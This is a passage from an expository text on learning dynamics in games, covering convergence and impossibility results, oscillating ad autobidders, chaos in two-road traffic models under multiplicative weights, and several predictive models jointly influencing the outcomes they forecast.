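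Whether the average or the daily behaviour matters more depends on how often someone deals with the system. A commuter who buys a ticket every morning at a fluctuating fare pays roughly the average over time. Someone who applies for one mortgage gets that day's terms, even if the terms were reasonable on average over the year. Daily behaviour also matters if outsiders can exploit it. In round 16, a new kicker that always shot right would gain 0.108 points per kick from the keeper, even though the keeper's average behaviour looks unbeatable.

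A developer who wants a finished program has a similar problem, because a keeper whose training stops at round 16 favours the left. One solution is to save every version and pick one at random for each kick, much as Farina and Perdomo's school district picks a model for each pupil.

### Rules that anticipate the other side

Another solution is to change the learning rule. In the extragradient method, each program first works out where the other would be after an ordinary step, and then adjusts its own behaviour as if the other were already there. For the penalty game this gives

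x′ = x − η(y + ηx) and y′ = y + η(x − ηy).

The extra terms pull both values towards zero. Each round now multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 − η² + η⁴), so with η = 0.1 the distance halves about every 139 rounds instead of doubling.

Optimistic methods get a similar effect by using memory of the previous round. Each program responds as if the other's latest change will continue, so the kicker responds to twice the keeper's current lean, minus the keeper's previous lean. With the same learning rate, the distance eventually halves about every 137 rounds.

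The 2022 paper by Milionis and colleagues cites proofs that versions of both methods converge to Nash equilibria in zero-sum games. It attributes interest in such methods partly to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data, such as images, and another tries to tell it from real data. The developer trains both networks and can give them the same learning rule.

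Competitors have no such control over each other. If only the kicker uses the extragradient method and the keeper keeps the ordinary rule, the spiral stops growing, but the two programs go round the same oval forever. The kicker must also predict the keeper's next step, which requires knowing the keeper's learning rule and payoffs, though in a zero-sum game those payoffs are simply the opposite of the kicker's own. An optimistic program needs only a record of what the other side did, but it still relies on the other side continuing in the same direction. All these calculations also assume that each program sees the other's exact preference, when in practice it might have to estimate that preference from a few dozen kicks.

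### Learners who don't know each other's payoffs

In most games, a learner cannot work out the others' payoffs from its own. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that under certain conditions this ignorance alone prevents a large class of learning rules from guaranteeing convergence to Nash equilibrium.

- The rule is uncoupled. Each learner may use its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not the payoffs of others.
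- Strategies change smoothly in continuous time, without randomness, and the change depends only on the current strategies.
- Each game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The rule must reach it from every starting point, and small departures from it must die away exponentially.

No rule satisfies all three in every such game, or even in every game close to certain examples. Hart and Mas-Colell do not assume that the learners are rational or even that they try to raise their payoffs, so making the learners cleverer would not help.

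One of their proofs uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. The game is like three food vans each choosing between a north and a south square every day. Van 1 earns 1 if it avoids van 2, van 2 if it avoids van 3, and van 3 if it avoids van 1. Otherwise a van earns nothing. In the only equilibrium, each van picks each square with probability 1/2.

Suppose that vans 2 and 3 do this while van 1 goes north 51 per cent of the time. We want van 1 to correct its strategy. But consider a slightly different game, in which van 3 earns 1.04 instead of 1 when it is in the north and van 1 is in the south. In that game 51 per cent is van 1's equilibrium strategy, so the rule must leave it unchanged. Van 1's payoffs and everything it can see are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must leave its strategy unchanged in the original game too.

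By the same argument, none of the vans corrects its own small departures from equilibrium, so any correction has to come from how the vans react to each other. Convergence would require the growth rates of small departures to all be negative, but a standard result in linear algebra implies that they add up to zero.

### What coordination and chance can achieve

Learners can still reach a correlated equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. A traffic light creates this kind of equilibrium by linking drivers' choices so that each driver does best to obey it as long as the others do. Learners don't need a signal like this, because the history of play can coordinate them in a similar way. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, only half seriously, a law of conservation of coordination, under which the process that leads to an equilibrium must involve coordination if the equilibrium itself does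 not. They also cite rules that stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

Randomness and memory can help a group settle. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) describe a simple rule in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*. A participant repeats their choice if nobody changed their choice between the last two rounds and their own was a best response. Otherwise, they pick an option at random. In every game that has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the group will eventually play such an equilibrium twice in a row by chance and then stay there. No uncoupled rule that treats every round alike can guarantee this in every such game if participants remember only one round.

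But this search is slow. With ten participants, two options each and one equilibrium, the group needs about a million rounds on average, because everyone must hit on the equilibrium twice in a row and the chance each time is 1 in 1,024. With twenty participants, it needs about a trillion. Hart and Mas-Colell call such methods forms of exhaustive search. Similar searches with longer memories can find approximate equilibria in games where participants must randomise. But the search works only because participants sometimes try options that look bad. If the food vans avoid even just the option that is currently worst, they never converge.

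In many games, participants can settle without such a long search. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) describes a result by Young for weakly acyclic games, in which participants can reach an equilibrium from any starting point through some sequence of best responses, made one participant at a time. Young proved that participants in these games eventually reach an equilibrium if each switches to a best response only with some probability. In the dropped phone call, for example, if both people ring or both wait, and each then changes plan with a probability of one half, there is an even chance at every attempt that exactly one of them will change, which reconnects the call. Settling may still be bad for everyone else, as when pricing programs settle on high prices, which a later section discusses.

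### Learners who know the whole game

Knowing everyone's payoffs would remove Hart and Mas-Colell's obstacle, but another remains. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) allow the learning rule to use everything about the game. They require the rule to be continuous, to involve no randomness, and to leave strategies unchanged at every Nash equilibrium. Their strict definition of convergence requires that every combination of strategies can be assigned a height so that the learners always move downhill unless they are at an equilibrium. Equilibria that form a connected set must all have the same height.

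For some games no rule meets these conditions. The example in the proof has two players with three options each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all possible strategies has no hole in it. If the learners moved downhill from everywhere else, the whole space would eventually flow onto the loop. A continuous rule cannot do this because it would have to tear the space, just as pushing a disc of dough out to its rim would tear a hole in the middle.

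The theorem rules out less than it may seem to. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that a simple rule reaches a Nash equilibrium from every start in every game by choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving everyone straight towards it. Papadimitriou and Piliouras also helped prove the 2023 theorem. In the example with the loop, the straight-line rule fails only the strict definition. Some of its paths start right beside one equilibrium on the loop and end at another. Both equilibria have the same height, so the path between them cannot run downhill all the way.

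The loop also depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost all games lack such ties, and in those games the straight-line rule meets even the strict definition.

Accepting approximate equilibria, where nobody could gain more than a small fixed amount by deviating, does not always make convergence possible. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues find games in which no rule converges even to these outcomes. Their method works for amounts up to about 0.09, and the result still holds if the payoffs change slightly. But this version requires the rule to stay put at every approximate equilibrium, which is a strong requirement for learners who could still gain a little. The theorem does not apply to rules that use chance. Even jumping to random strategies will eventually bring the learners close to an equilibrium, though it may take extremely long.

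To use the straight-line rule, somebody must first find the equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard in general, like the search for a stable model when predictions strongly influence their own data. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always converges has steps that cannot be computed efficiently. They prove this for two families of rules, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, but the general question is open. If they are right, learners could follow a path to equilibrium in every game but could not efficiently compute its direction.

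### Automated bidders with spending targets

Online advertising relies heavily on programs that adjust their bids in response to each other. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who wants the largest gap between value and price should therefore bid what the item is worth to them. Bidding more could only make them win an item that costs more than it is worth to them, and bidding less could only make them miss a bargain. This is true whatever the others bid, so bidders have no reason to adapt to each other.

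Many advertisers give their bidding program a different goal, such as getting as many sales as possible at an average cost of at most $2. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, show that truthful bidding is then no longer best, even before any learning takes place. In their example, a program that must not spend more in total than its purchases are worth bids truthfully and wins two items, together worth $8, for $7. If it raises all its bids by a sixth, it also wins an item worth $7 for $8. It has then spent $15 on items worth $15, which still meets the target and gives it nearly twice as much value.

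The program has to learn the right markup. Paes Leme and colleagues at Google model a program that multiplies every value by the same number. It raises this multiplier while its target leaves room to spend more and lowers it when it overspends.

They prove that two such bidders settle if their multipliers stay within bounds, although there may be more than one pair of multipliers they can settle on. In one example, each bidder values a different item at 2 and the other item at 1. Both could keep a multiplier of 2, but even the slightest difference between their multipliers grows until one is 2 and the other is 1.

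With three bidders the multipliers can cycle forever. Suppose that each bidder usually wins one item, and that the next bidder in a ring sets the price it pays:

| Favourite item of | Usual winner's value | Bidder who sets the price | That bidder's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | Bidder 3 | 1 |
| Bidder 2 | 2 | Bidder 1 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 2 | Bidder 2 | 1 |

If bidder 1 raises its bids, bidder 2 has to pay more and lowers its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its bids, which makes bidder 1's favourite item more expensive, so bidder 1 lowers its bids. Each bidder in the ring moves its bids in the opposite direction to the bidder before it. With an odd number of bidders, a rise comes back as a fall and the bid multipliers oscillate, whereas with an even number it comes back as a rise and the multipliers settle, alternating between high and low around the ring. In simulations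 of nine bidders in three linked rings, the multipliers moved in a pattern that never exactly repeated.

An advertiser might not notice any of this. The multiplier changes in proportion to the money to spare, so the total to spare over a period is proportional to the multiplier's net change. If the multiplier stays within bounds, the average amount to spare approaches zero as the period gets longer. A monthly report could therefore show that the program met its target even though its bids rose and fell all month.

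The auction's payment rule also affects whether the multipliers settle. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated auctions in which the price mixed the second-highest bid with the winner's own. In the market they tested, the oscillations stopped once the winner's own bid made up about 15 per cent of the price. They also prove that in a pure first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid, every multiplier settles at 1 in any market. However, multiplying every value by the same number may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction, so advertisers might switch to programs that behave differently.

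The model assumes that the programs predict values and competition perfectly and that the same items are for sale at every moment. Paes Leme and colleagues support it with proofs and simulations but not with records from real auctions, so how often advertising markets cycle this way remains unknown.

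## Chaos in repeated learning

In the penalty game, two learning programs circled the equilibrium in a pattern simple enough to continue by hand. Other learning rules are just as simple but can lead to chaos, even when many drivers are only learning to choose between two roads.

### Two roads

*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) models a large population of drivers who make the same trip every day and choose between two roads. Each road takes longer the more drivers use it. After each trip, the drivers learn how long both roads took and update their choices by multiplicative weights, multiplying each road's weight by a number below 1 raised to the power of that road's travel time. The slower road's weight shrinks by a larger proportion, so fewer drivers take it the next day.

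Let x be the share of drivers on road one, and b the share at which both roads take equally long, which is the Nash equilibrium. The next day's share is

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))),

where a is the learning rate times the strength of congestion. The rule is easier to follow in terms of the odds, x/(1 − x). Each day multiplies the odds by exp(−a(x − b)), so their logarithm falls by a(x − b). If road one has more than its equilibrium share, its odds fall, and if it has less, they rise.

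Suppose that x is above b by a small gap e. The log-odds are then above their equilibrium value by about e/(b(1 − b)), and the update lowers them by ae. Converted back into a share, the next day's gap is

e × (1 − ab(1 − b)).

The gap shrinks only if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, so the equilibrium is stable only while a is below 2/(b(1 − b)). If b is 0.7, that limit is about 9.5.

With a = 5 the factor is −0.05. A start of 60 per cent leads to 71 per cent the next day and 70 per cent the day after. With a = 12 the factor is −1.52, and the shares run

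60, 83, 50, 91, 45, 94, …

before they settle into alternating between about 46 and 94 per cent. All the drivers respond to the same news, so too many of them leave the crowded road at once. The mean of 46 and 94 is still 70.

As *a* rises further, the two-day cycle gives way to a four-day cycle at about 12.9, then to cycles of eight days, sixteen days and so on. Each new cycle occurs over a narrower range of *a*. Chotibut and colleagues measured these ranges and found that each is about 4.669 times as wide as the next. Physicists have found the same ratio in many other systems that become chaotic through repeated doubling.

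### A tenth of a percentage point

Beyond the doublings, small differences in the starting split of drivers begin to matter. The table follows two cities with a = 16 and b = 0.7, identical except that one starts with 60.0 per cent of its drivers on road one and the other with 60.1 per cent.

| Day | First city | Second city | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.1% | 0.1 |
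| 4 | 71.5% | 71.2% | 0.4 |
| 6 | 78.2% | 76.4% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 49.2% | 53.8% | 4.6 |
| 11 | 73.2% | 78.9% | 5.7 |
| 12 | 62.0% | 47.4% | 14.7 |

The gap grows about 150-fold in twelve days, or about 1.5-fold a day on average. The growth is uneven. On day 3, nearly everyone in both cities is on road one, and the gap is less than a hundredth of a point.

The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of this daily growth. A system is Lyapunov chaotic if the exponent is positive, so that nearby starts move apart exponentially until the gap is about as large as the system allows. Measuring the start more accurately therefore extends a forecast only a little. If the gap grows by a factor of 1.5 a day, a traffic office that measured the starting share ten times as accurately could forecast only five or six days further ahead.

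Li–Yorke chaos is a different property, named after a 1975 paper by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. It requires an uncountable set of starting points, meaning too many to number one by one. The paths from any two of these points must repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart. Chotibut and colleagues note that chaos has no universally accepted definition, and these are only two of several.

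Neither kind is random. If the first city started again at exactly 60 per cent, it would go through the same days, whereas a city that chose its shares by lottery would not. An observer without the formula could tell the two apart by comparing similar days. The first city has about 29 per cent of its drivers on road one on day 2 and 28 per cent on day 9, and the share the next day is 99.7 per cent both times. In the lottery city, the days that followed two similar days would be no more alike than any other days.

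A limit cycle also follows a fixed rule, but small errors shrink over time. With a = 12, cities that start at 60.0 and 60.1 per cent both end up alternating between the same two shares, so a forecast for a day next year can be as accurate as one for next week.

### Why three days matter

With a = 18, a start of 60 per cent leads to a three-day cycle of about 18, 100 and 92 per cent. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous rule of this kind, which turns one number into the next, must be chaotic in their sense if it has a cycle of length three. The rule at a = 18 is therefore chaotic, even though this cycle looks more orderly than the traffic at a = 16.

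To see why, call the range between 18 and 92 per cent the middle, and the range between 92 and 100 the top. After one day, a share of 18 per cent moves to 100, 92 moves to 18, and 100 moves to 92. The rule has no jumps, so the shares that started in the middle now cover everything from 18 to 100, which is both ranges, and those that started in the top cover the middle.

A path in the middle can therefore stay there or go to the top, while a path at the top can go to the middle. So every sequence of "middle" and "top" without two tops in a row has a starting share that produces it. There are 144 such sequences for ten days and 17,711 for twenty. Some sequences repeat every four days, every five, or every any other number of days, and some never repeat.

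Yet this variety would probably never appear in a city with a = 18, because almost every starting point leads to the three-day cycle and the exceptions are too rare to hit by chance. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos therefore shows that complicated paths exist, but it doesn't show that a typical system will follow one.

Chotibut and colleagues prove that for any b other than 0.5, a three-day cycle exists once a is large enough. If b is 0.5, the two roads are identical and chaos never occurs. Drivers settle at an even split if a is at most 8, and almost every starting split leads to a two-day cycle if a is larger. But with three or more roads, even identical ones, enough traffic always produces Li–Yorke chaos.

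### More drivers, longer journeys

More drivers cause stronger congestion, so a grows with the number of drivers. If a is the number of drivers divided by 2,000 and b = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable above about 19,000 drivers. Chotibut and colleagues call this limit the network's carrying capacity. A smaller learning rate raises the limit in proportion but never removes it.

In this model the equilibrium also gives the lowest possible total travel time, so any extra time comes from the fluctuations. As a fraction of the minimum, the extra is

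(average of (x − b)²) / (b(1 − b)).

| Drivers | a | Share on road one | Extra travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | Settles at 70% | None |
| 24,000 | 12 | 46%, 94%, repeating | 27% |
| 32,000 | 16 | Irregular | 29% in the first two weeks |
| 36,000 | 18 | 18%, 100%, 92%, repeating | 65% |

The result can be even worse when the roads are identical. With 32,000 drivers, 98 per cent of the traffic takes one road and then the other, and the extra time is 92 per cent. As the number of drivers grows, the extra time approaches 100 per cent.

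With 24,000 drivers, an individual would do better to stop learning and always take the same road. On either road, their average travel time would be the same as at the equilibrium. The drivers who keep adjusting spend 27 per cent longer travelling, because on any day most of them are on the crowded road. Their average choices match the equilibrium exactly, but their regret doesn't shrink towards zero, so multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate no longer behaves as a no-regret algorithm in traffic this heavy.

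### Games of conflict

A second line of research concerns games between two players. Cheung and Piliouras followed a whole region of starting points instead of comparing two. If the region's volume grows exponentially, some of the points in it must be moving apart exponentially. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, by Cheung and Tao (2020), explains and extends this result.

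In the penalty game, for example, each round near the equilibrium stretches distances by √(1 + η²), where η is the learning rate, and so multiplies areas by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, areas grow by 1 per cent a round and double in about 70 rounds. Cheung and Piliouras proved that multiplicative weights causes this kind of expansion in every nontrivial two-player zero-sum game, for any small enough learning rate. Their proof measures distance in the players' running totals of points for each option, not directly in their choices.

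Growth of this kind doesn't always make a game hard to forecast. In the early rounds of the penalty game, errors grow only in proportion to the spiral, as they did with the price of the fly book. Forecasting becomes difficult later, when the players are near the edge of their range and, according to Cheung and Tao, fluctuate there irregularly.

Most games mix conflict with common interest, and Cheung and Tao separate the two. If an outcome gives one player 5 points and the other 1, they share a common part of 3 each and a conflicting part of +2 and −2. The conflicting parts expand the region of starting points and the common parts shrink it. For games like the penalty game, in which each player has two options and the equilibrium is in the centre, the factor near the equilibrium is

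1 + η²(z² − c²),

where z is the size of the conflicting part and c that of the common part. Volume therefore grows if conflict outweighs common interest.

The optimistic version of multiplicative weights does the opposite of the standard version. It settles in zero-sum games but is Lyapunov chaotic in two-player coordination games, where both players always receive the same payoff. A developer who chose it to prevent cycling in zero-sum games could therefore cause instability in coordination games.

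Cheung and Tao also connect chaos to the practical problem that computers round off every calculation, and different machines do it differently. They quote a 2017 talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi described how one team's error rate rose from under 25 per cent to about 99.97 per cent after a change to the rounding inside a machine-learning program. A single failed training run doesn't prove that the process was chaotic, but it shows that a small change in rounding can greatly affect the result.

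### How common is chaos?

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in rock-paper-scissors in 2002. They studied replicator dynamics, the version of multiplicative weights in which players adjust continuously instead of in steps, and calculated its Lyapunov exponents. Overshooting can't explain their result, since there are no steps. In the two-road problem, by contrast, a single share that moved continuously towards equilibrium would stop there.

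Later work looked at games with many strategies and no special structure. Galla and Farmer (2013) studied two-player games in which players learn by experience-weighted attraction, a rule from behavioural economics under which they respond to past payoffs but gradually forget them. They found chaos over a large range of the rule's settings. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that chaos is also prevalent in games with many players. In simulations of two-player games, Pangallo and colleagues found limit cycles and chaos where one player's gain tended to be the other's loss, which fits the role of conflict in Cheung and Tao's formula.

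Cheung and Tao prove that multiplicative weights is Lyapunov chaotic almost everywhere for a set of two-player games that has positive volume in the space of all such games. A game with randomly chosen payoffs therefore has a nonzero chance of being in that set. Zero-sum games alone have no volume in that space, because the slightest change to one payoff destroys their exact balance. The proof shows that chaos doesn't need a perfectly arranged game, but it doesn't establish how large the chance is. Random payoffs are also a doubtful guide to markets or roads, whose payoffs have a good deal of structure.

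### Strong responses and large numbers

These results have encouraged the view that large groups of learning systems will generally be chaotic. The two-road model supports this view only under particular assumptions about how drivers learn, several of which are easy to relax.

One assumption is that responses get stronger as the population grows. In the model, drivers respond to the difference in minutes between the two roads, and ten times as many drivers make that difference ten times as large. If drivers responded to the percentage difference instead, the value of a would not depend on the number of drivers. Chotibut and colleagues object that measuring travel times as a fraction of the worst possible jam only hides the problem, because the unit then grows with the city. That is a fair objection to a guarantee about regret, but we can't determine mathematically how people respond to longer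 delays.

*Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, by Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), cites experiments in which people often respond strongly to differences in payoff, with a measured intensity of choice sometimes in double digits. These results make strong responses plausible, but they describe individuals in laboratory games, while the parameter *a* describes a whole population.

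### Learning rates that change

Many guarantees about learning assume that the learning rate shrinks over time, often in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Chaos then eventually ends if the population stays the same. With 32,000 drivers, a would start at 16 and fall below the stability limit of 9.5 on the third day. It would start at 500 with a million drivers and take more than seven years to fall below the limit.

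Chotibut and colleagues note that a growing population can cancel the effect of a shrinking rate. To keep a at 16, the number of drivers must grow with the square root of the number of days. This growth is slow in the long run, as they say, but in the first year the city would need to go from 32,000 drivers to about 611,000. The delay before learning settles seems the more practical concern. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related method failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule.

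A learning rate can also adapt to past results. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) models drivers who compare how the two roads have performed on average. They take smaller steps when one road has clearly been better, to avoid overshooting, and larger steps when the roads look alike, in the hope of learning something new.

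In chaotic traffic, this rule undermines itself by pushing the learning rate toward its highest value. The rule sets that value for equally good roads, and the roads' average records become more and more alike however wildly the daily shares vary. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that the resulting system is Li–Yorke chaotic for any b other than 0.5. The theorem about three-day cycles doesn't apply here, because the rule for updating the shares changes from day to day. Their proof instead takes sequences of zeros and ones and, for each, constructs a starting point whose path visits one of two separate ranges at each set time, with the digits determining which.

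The proof requires the learning rate to stay above a threshold, so it doesn't cover a rule that reduces the rate until traffic stabilizes and then keeps it low. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues also warn that typical paths may avoid the chaotic starting points, or that a path may behave chaotically for a while and then fall into a cycle. In one of their simulations, the same starting point led to lasting chaos under the adaptive rate but to a repeating cycle under a fixed rate equal to the adaptive rate's final value.

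### Forgetting

Under multiplicative weights, the odds contain the effect of every past day. Bielawski and colleagues study drivers who forget. Before each update, their model raises the old odds to the power 1 − σ, so when σ = 0.5, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1. With b = 0.4 and no forgetting, chaos appears as a grows. With σ = 0.25 it appears only at a much larger a, and with σ = 0.5 the traffic never gets more complicated than a two-day cycle.

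They prove that for large a almost every start ends in a two-day cycle if b lies between

(1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ),

while outside this range they find chaos. With σ = 0.5 the range is from 0.33 to 0.67. Roads with b = 0.7 need σ above about 0.57, so drivers must discard more than half of their accumulated log-odds every day.

The three-day cycle at a = 18 shows how memory can keep drivers on a jammed road. On the second day nearly all the drivers are on road one. The resulting jam lowers the log-odds sharply, but they had risen so high that 92 per cent of drivers choose road one again. Most of them leave only after a second jam, whereas drivers who forget enough of their old experience leave after the first. Drivers who remember more can stay on the wrong road for one day or for several, depending on how far the last swing went, which makes the traffic pattern vary.

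Forgetting makes the traffic easier to forecast, but it doesn't make the equilibrium more stable. For identical roads the stability limit is

a = 4(2 − σ),

which falls from 8 without forgetting to 6 with σ = 0.5, and to 4 if drivers remember only yesterday. Journeys can get longer as well. With a = 18, b = 0.7 and σ = 0.6, the shares alternate between about 15 and 100 per cent, and the extra travel time is 93 per cent instead of the 65 per cent without forgetting. The average share on road one also drops to 58 per cent, so it no longer equals the equilibrium.

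This is compatible with the result about adaptive rates because the two methods change different parts of the rule. An adaptive rate changes how strongly drivers respond to the latest trip but keeps all their past experience, and in the proof it ends up at a constant high value. Forgetting reduces the influence of past experience every day.

### Not everyone at once

The model also has every driver reconsider every day. Suppose instead that a random part of the population reconsiders and splits as the formula prescribes, while the rest repeat yesterday's choice. If s is the part that reconsiders, the gap from equilibrium is multiplied each day by

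1 − s × ab(1 − b).

With b = 0.7, the equilibrium is stable again if fewer than 79 per cent of drivers reconsider (for a = 12) or fewer than 53 per cent (for a = 18). If half reconsider and a = 18, a city that starts at 60 per cent returns to 70 per cent in shrinking swings. Staggered updates are therefore very effective at restoring stability in this model, and real drivers presumably don't all change their habits on the same night.

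Large simultaneous steps can cause chaos under other learning rules too. In *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) study populations in which people compare their results with those of other choices. Each person does best by choosing the opposite of what a randomly chosen partner does. The paper shows that such comparisons can produce Li–Yorke chaos if enough time passes between rounds of switching, although the same kind of game gives reliable predictions in continuous time. Some of the rules are artificial, but another is a slight modification of a standard rule in which people copy somebody who is doing better, with a probability proportional to the difference in results.

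### Drivers who differ

Differences between learners do not always prevent instability. Suppose half the drivers are cautious, with an a of 5, and would settle if they were the only drivers, while the other half are hasty, with an a of 19. If both groups split 70 to 30 at the equilibrium, the average of the two values determines whether a small departure grows or shrinks. That average is 12, which is high enough to make the mixed population unstable, so the cautious drivers keep switching too.

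Chotibut and colleagues simulated mixed populations, such as one with values of 10 and 30, and found complicated patterns that didn't settle. A 2025 study by Bielawski and others, cited by Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, also found chaos in mixed populations. A mixture still helps if it contains enough slow learners to bring the average below the limit.

### Chance

The formulas assume an infinitely large population, which removes the effect of chance. In a real city of 32,000 drivers who each choose road one with probability 0.7, the share on that road would vary by about a quarter of a percentage point from day to day through chance alone. That is more than the starting difference between the two cities in the table, which grew to 15 points in twelve days. Even a forecaster who knew the rule perfectly could probably not predict the share two weeks ahead.

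With 10,000 drivers and a = 5, chance moves the share by about half a percentage point, but each deviation shrinks to a twentieth of its size by the next day. Noise is therefore harmless in a stable system, but in a chaotic one it adds new errors that the dynamics amplify. It also makes chaos harder to recognise in records, because similar days are no longer followed by exactly similar ones.

### What remains predictable

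Some forecasts are reliable even in the chaotic city. Today's share of drivers on road one determines tomorrow's. With a = 16 and a starting share of 60 per cent, the share always stays between 25 and 99.8 per cent.

The long-run average is the most useful of these forecasts, and the log-odds explain why it holds. They fall by a(x − b) each day, so after n days

sum of all the (x − b) = (first log-odds − latest log-odds) / a.

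The share stays away from 0 and 100 per cent, so the log-odds, and therefore the right-hand side, stay bounded. Dividing by n shows that the average of x approaches b at a rate we can calculate in advance. For the city that starts at 60 per cent, the average over the first hundred days must lie between 69.6 and 70.1 per cent. The two cities in the table already average 70.0 and 70.3 per cent over their first twelve days, although by then their daily shares are unrelated.

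Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove the same result for their adaptive learning rates. If travel times rise with a power of the traffic instead of in proportion to it, the average share can differ from the equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues show that the two roads still take equally long on average in this case. A planner could therefore estimate a year's wear on each road without being able to predict which one will be jammed on a given day.

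Average travel time is harder to forecast because it depends on the size of the swings. For b = 0.61, Chotibut and colleagues found numbers of drivers at which two cycles are possible. Both have the same average share, but one has larger swings and therefore a longer average travel time. The starting point determines which cycle the city follows.

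## Several predictive models acting on the same outcome

In the two-road model, drivers learned from their own journeys. Many real drivers follow an app instead, and several apps forecast the same roads. An app's developer can test how much its own forecasts change the traffic, but measuring the combined effect of all the apps is much harder. According to Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for a single learner, retraining settles if each change in the model leads to a smaller change in the next one. Several models can each meet that condition alone and still be unstable when they act together.

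### Four apps and a coast road

An invented example shows how. On holiday weekends, the coast road to a resort would save drivers one hour over the jammed motorway if no app mentioned it. Several apps forecast the saving, and all announce the same figure θ, in hours. The more they promise, the more drivers take the coast road and the less time it saves:

y = 1 − Lθ.

The collective influence, L, is the summed effect of all the apps' forecasts on the outcome. If each app lowers the saving by 0.3 hours for every hour of saving it forecasts, L is 0.3 times the number of apps. After each weekend, every app refits fully, so its next forecast is the saving drivers actually got.

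A forecast of 1/(1 + L) would come true, and each refit multiplies the forecast's difference from that value by −L. The forecasts therefore settle only if L is below 1. A negative forecast in the table means the coast road is predicted to be slower than the motorway.

| Apps | L | Forecasts on successive weekends (hours) | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0, 1, 0.70, 0.79, 0.76, 0.77 | 0.77 |
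| 3 | 0.9 | 0, 1, 0.10, 0.91, 0.18, 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0, 1, −0.20, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 | 0.45 |

Three apps settle, but the error takes 44 weekends to fall below 1 per cent of its original size. Four apps overshoot further each weekend. Yet if any one of the four retrained while the other three kept their forecasts fixed, its error would shrink to 0.3 times its previous size each weekend, and its developer would conclude that retraining was safe. The apps don't need to start with the same forecast for this result to hold, because they all refit to the same outcome and their forecasts match after one weekend.

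Smaller steps help. If each app moves only a fraction η of the way from its forecast to the outcome, the distance is multiplied by 1 − η(1 + L), and the forecasts settle if

η < 2/(1 + L).

For four apps the limit on the step is 0.91, and a step of one half cuts the error to a tenth of its previous size every weekend. The best step is 1/(1 + L), but choosing it requires knowing the influence of all the apps. A developer who believed their app was alone would choose 1/1.3, or about 0.77. That step still works if five apps use it, but with six the forecasts diverge. Retraining in turn also lets the four apps settle, even with full refits, if the traffic responds to each app's new forecast before the next app retrains.

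### Many models and one distribution map

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies the same problem for models that learn from features. In its example, several hedge funds forecast a price from economic data and then move the price by trading on their forecasts. Funds with more capital move the price more.

The distribution map now depends on every deployed model. Each model predicts the outcome by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The outcome is

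y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ) · x + noise,

where x is the list of features, θ⁰ contains the weights that would apply if no model had any influence, θ¹ to θⁿ are the weights of the n models, and λ₁ to λₙ measure their influence. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The minus signs make every forecast partly self-defeating, as on the coast road. L is the sum of the λs. Each model's weights must be zero or more and add up to 1.

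The models learn by exponentiated gradient descent, which is multiplicative weights with features in place of options. In each round, a model computes the slope of its loss with respect to each weight, treating the current data as fixed. It then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × that slope) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

In this setting, a set of models is performatively stable exactly when it is performatively optimal, meaning that it minimizes the models' total loss. The models can shift the outcome's average but cannot reduce its noise, so unlike the forecaster in the coin example, they cannot make the outcome easier to predict.

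The proof compares the slopes of two losses at a stable point, where all the models have the same weights because they are fitting the same data. If model i changes a weight there, the total loss changes 1 + nλᵢ times as fast as the model's own loss would on fixed data. That factor is positive, so both slopes have the same sign, and if retraining can't reduce the models' own losses, the total loss can't be reduced either. "Optimal" refers only to the forecasters' errors, so a price that the funds predict as well as possible may still be bad for everyone else.

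### Small steps and large influence

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed amount of influence, the models converge to this point if their learning rates are small enough. The models may have many features, different learning rates and different starting weights, as long as the ratio between the largest and smallest rate is bounded and every weight starts above zero. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, such as the rule's fixed points being isolated from one another. The proof uses a quantity that always falls when the models adjust continuously, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, and shows that models adjusting in small enough steps follow nearly the same path.

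The second result fixes the learning rate and lets the influence grow. It assumes two features and a common learning rate. Since a model's weights add up to 1, a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes the whole model. If all the models start alike, they stay alike, and p follows exactly the same rule as the share of drivers on road one in the previous section, with

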